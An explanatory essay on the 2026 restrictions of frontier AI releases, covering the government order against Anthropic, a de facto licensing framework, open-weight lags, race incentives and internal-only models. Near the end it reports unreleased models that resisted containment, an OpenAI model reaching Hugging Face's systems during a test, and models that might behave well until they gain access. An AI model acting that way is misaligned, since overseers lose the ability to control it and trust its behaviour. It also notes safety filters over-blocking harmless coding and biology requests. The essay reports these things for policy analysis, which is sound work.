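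A new filter and a set of promises ended the dispute. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic also agreed to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to report serious failures quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research. The filter blocked customers' harmless requests more often during routine coding, and some customers also complained that Fable 5 would no longer answer basic questions about biology.

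Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with fear of the model. The quick reversal doesn't settle this, because one would expect it whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or the danger had never been great.

OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction, which suggests that the feud wasn't the whole explanation. On 26 June it confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI agreed under pressure from the administration, but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It released the models more widely in July, so the restriction ended within five weeks of the announcement.

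### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

Both restrictions followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which AI developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security explains that the president would have needed authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress to create one lawfully.

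Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the result is in practice a licensing system, in which a seller needs permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Developers can formally decline to take part in the framework. But Anthropic had already resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and the government used export controls to remove the model anyway. Any developer deciding whether to take part now knows that the government has used this power.

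The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 26 June, when the only evidence was the order against Anthropic and the first reports about GPT-5.6. Two cases within a month are not many, but they involved two leading American developers, and both complied.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but the framework lacks much of what makes a licence useful. California's rules for driverless cars are public, so Waymo and its critics can read what the company must do at each stage. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.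 While the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating Anthropic and its competitors alike.

Anthropic's June statement supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would also be harder to challenge in court than the current framework. A company could argue today that the framework is an unlawful licence, but it might lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling.

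### The restrictions of autumn 2026

On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model then open only to selected users, took first place in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later Google released a different version, Gemini 4 Neon. Companies often give chosen customers early access for commercial reasons, such as finding bugs or managing demand, so the limited access to Carbon is weak evidence that Google was holding back a dangerous model.

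On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new models more capable than those already on sale. The company explained that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

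Amodei separately announced that Anthropic will start training its next model in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep all of Anthropic's current models, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

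No regulator ordered the November pause, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than anything that happened in June. But Anthropic will also decide when its filters are good enough, so the pause depends on its judgement staying the same when sales are at stake. DJI voluntarily kept its flight locks for about ten years and then removed them.

| Restricted models | Who imposed the limit? | How long did it last? | What ended it? |
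|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | About two months, until a filtered version went on sale | New filters |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | The US Commerce Department | 19 days; 14 for some American users of Mythos 5 | A stronger filter and commitments to the government |
| GPT-5.6, announced 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | At most five weeks | A wider release after a government preview |
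| Gemini 4 Carbon, restricted on 28 October | Google | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, announced 30 November | Anthropic | Still in force in early December | Nothing yet; Anthropic wants better filters |

Better filters ended the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June and July, and the company expects better filters to end its November pause too. Limiting a model to selected customers has been a temporary measure that gives the developer time to build a version it can sell to everyone. After that, protection depends on the filters, which have to keep working against millions of users.

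### What a head start buys

Even a permanent restriction would protect people for only a limited time, because developers of open-weight models are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

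Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and gives it only to defenders, such as software companies and power grid owners. With a three-month lag, anyone can download a model about as good starting on 1 April. A six-month lag gives the defenders until 1 July, and a seven-month lag until 1 August.

How much those days are worth depends on what the defenders do with them. Imagine that the model finds 1,000 serious flaws on the first day, all in software that people use widely. If the defenders fix *r* flaws a month and have been working for *m* months, the number left is

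1,000 − *r* × *m*,

or zero if they have finished. The table compares three groups of defenders on the day the open-weight model arrives.

| Open-weight model arrives | 100 fixes a month from 1 January | 100 fixes a month from 1 March | 400 fixes a month from 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 700 flaws left | 900 | None |
| 1 July | 400 | 600 | None |
| 1 August | 300 | 500 | None |

Extending the lag from three months to six helps the slow group but still leaves it with 400 unfixed flaws. The fast group finishes in mid-March, before even the shortest lag ends. The late group spends its first two months in meetings, so it makes 200 fewer fixes however long the lag is.

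In this example, a flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the patch. A browser can update itself overnight, but a waterworks may run old control software that its manufacturer no longer supports, and its staff may not be able to stop the pumps to replace it. Publishing a patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers, which makes users who are slow to install it less safe than before. A small waterworks is unlikely to be among 200 selected partners, so it depends on its suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the patches.

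The lags are rough guides too. Raschka measured how far open-weight models trailed closed models that the public could already use. A restricted model may be well ahead of those and so take open-weight developers longer to match. They also can't train their models on the answers of a model they can't use. But another closed developer could release an equally capable model much sooner. Attackers also don't need the best model to exploit a flaw that a weaker one can find, as Anthropic's tests in June showed.

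A head start is worth less against biological threats. Software companies can send a fix to a billion devices in a few days, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population usually takes much longer than three months. Governments could use the time to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but American, British and European efforts to do this have already taken years.

Governments can't easily lengthen the lag. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls on published models can help only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government little room to regulate these models. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so even a new American law wouldn't apply directly to their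 developers.

### Why companies find it hard to wait

A developer that holds back its best model limits sales of its most expensive product. Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's previous top public model, and the restricted Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5. Each week of delay also gives competitors a chance to win customers who might not come back.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might all be better off waiting but each gains by releasing its model while the others wait. As in the race Carlsmith describes, their leaders can sincerely want a slower pace and still not slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

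Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the leading companies' shareholders want them to build quickly, and that stock-market listings could strengthen this incentive. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they might react differently if a delay started to reduce revenue.

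RANE warns that American limits on releases and exports could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell rival models abroad. Customers in other countries who can't rely on access to an American model have a reason to build their systems on one they can download and keep.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition can weaken safety but argues that it can also spread good practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in copying those practices. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and the approach works best for practices that cost little, such as hiring safety researchers, rather than a six-month release delay, which would lose a competitor sales.

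Amodei also wants legislation, which would remove some of the advantage of going first. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests a federal centre could decide when a company must pause training. Such a law would bind every American company but not developers in China, which is one reason Amodei also wants an agreement with the Chinese government.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and stop releasing their companies' strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can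 release them safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

If a company kept a model for internal use, far fewer people could misuse it. A criminal couldn't open an account, and the company could identify and monitor its own staff more easily than millions of customers. It could still sell products that use the model for particular jobs, such as scientific research, without letting customers use the model freely.

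But the model would still have access to the company's own tools. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so an internal model may be able to change software, run experiments on large computer systems and reach the internet. Keeping such a model internal would not keep it away from biology either. According to eWeek, scientists at Anthropic have used the unrestricted version of Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold, and the model carried out complicated steps without human help.

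A model can also be a danger outside the company before it is released. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model gained access to the systems of two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mills attributes the Hugging Face incident to unreleased models, so restricting customers would not have prevented it. Altman said the incident led OpenAI to pause its training.

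An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's answer addresses internal tools more directly, and its decision to limit employees' use of one model partly supports it. Outsiders cannot learn from either answer what a model can access inside the company.

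Keeping a model from the public also means that fewer independent researchers can look for its faults. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. This partly makes up for the loss, but a few evaluators can't try as many unusual situations as millions of customers would.

Internal models also help build their successors, so a fault in one could affect the next before anyone finds it. Amodei recommends a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model for this work. Anthropic is trying 14 days. Two weeks might be enough to catch a model that misbehaves openly in tests, but probably not one that behaves well until it has the access it needs.
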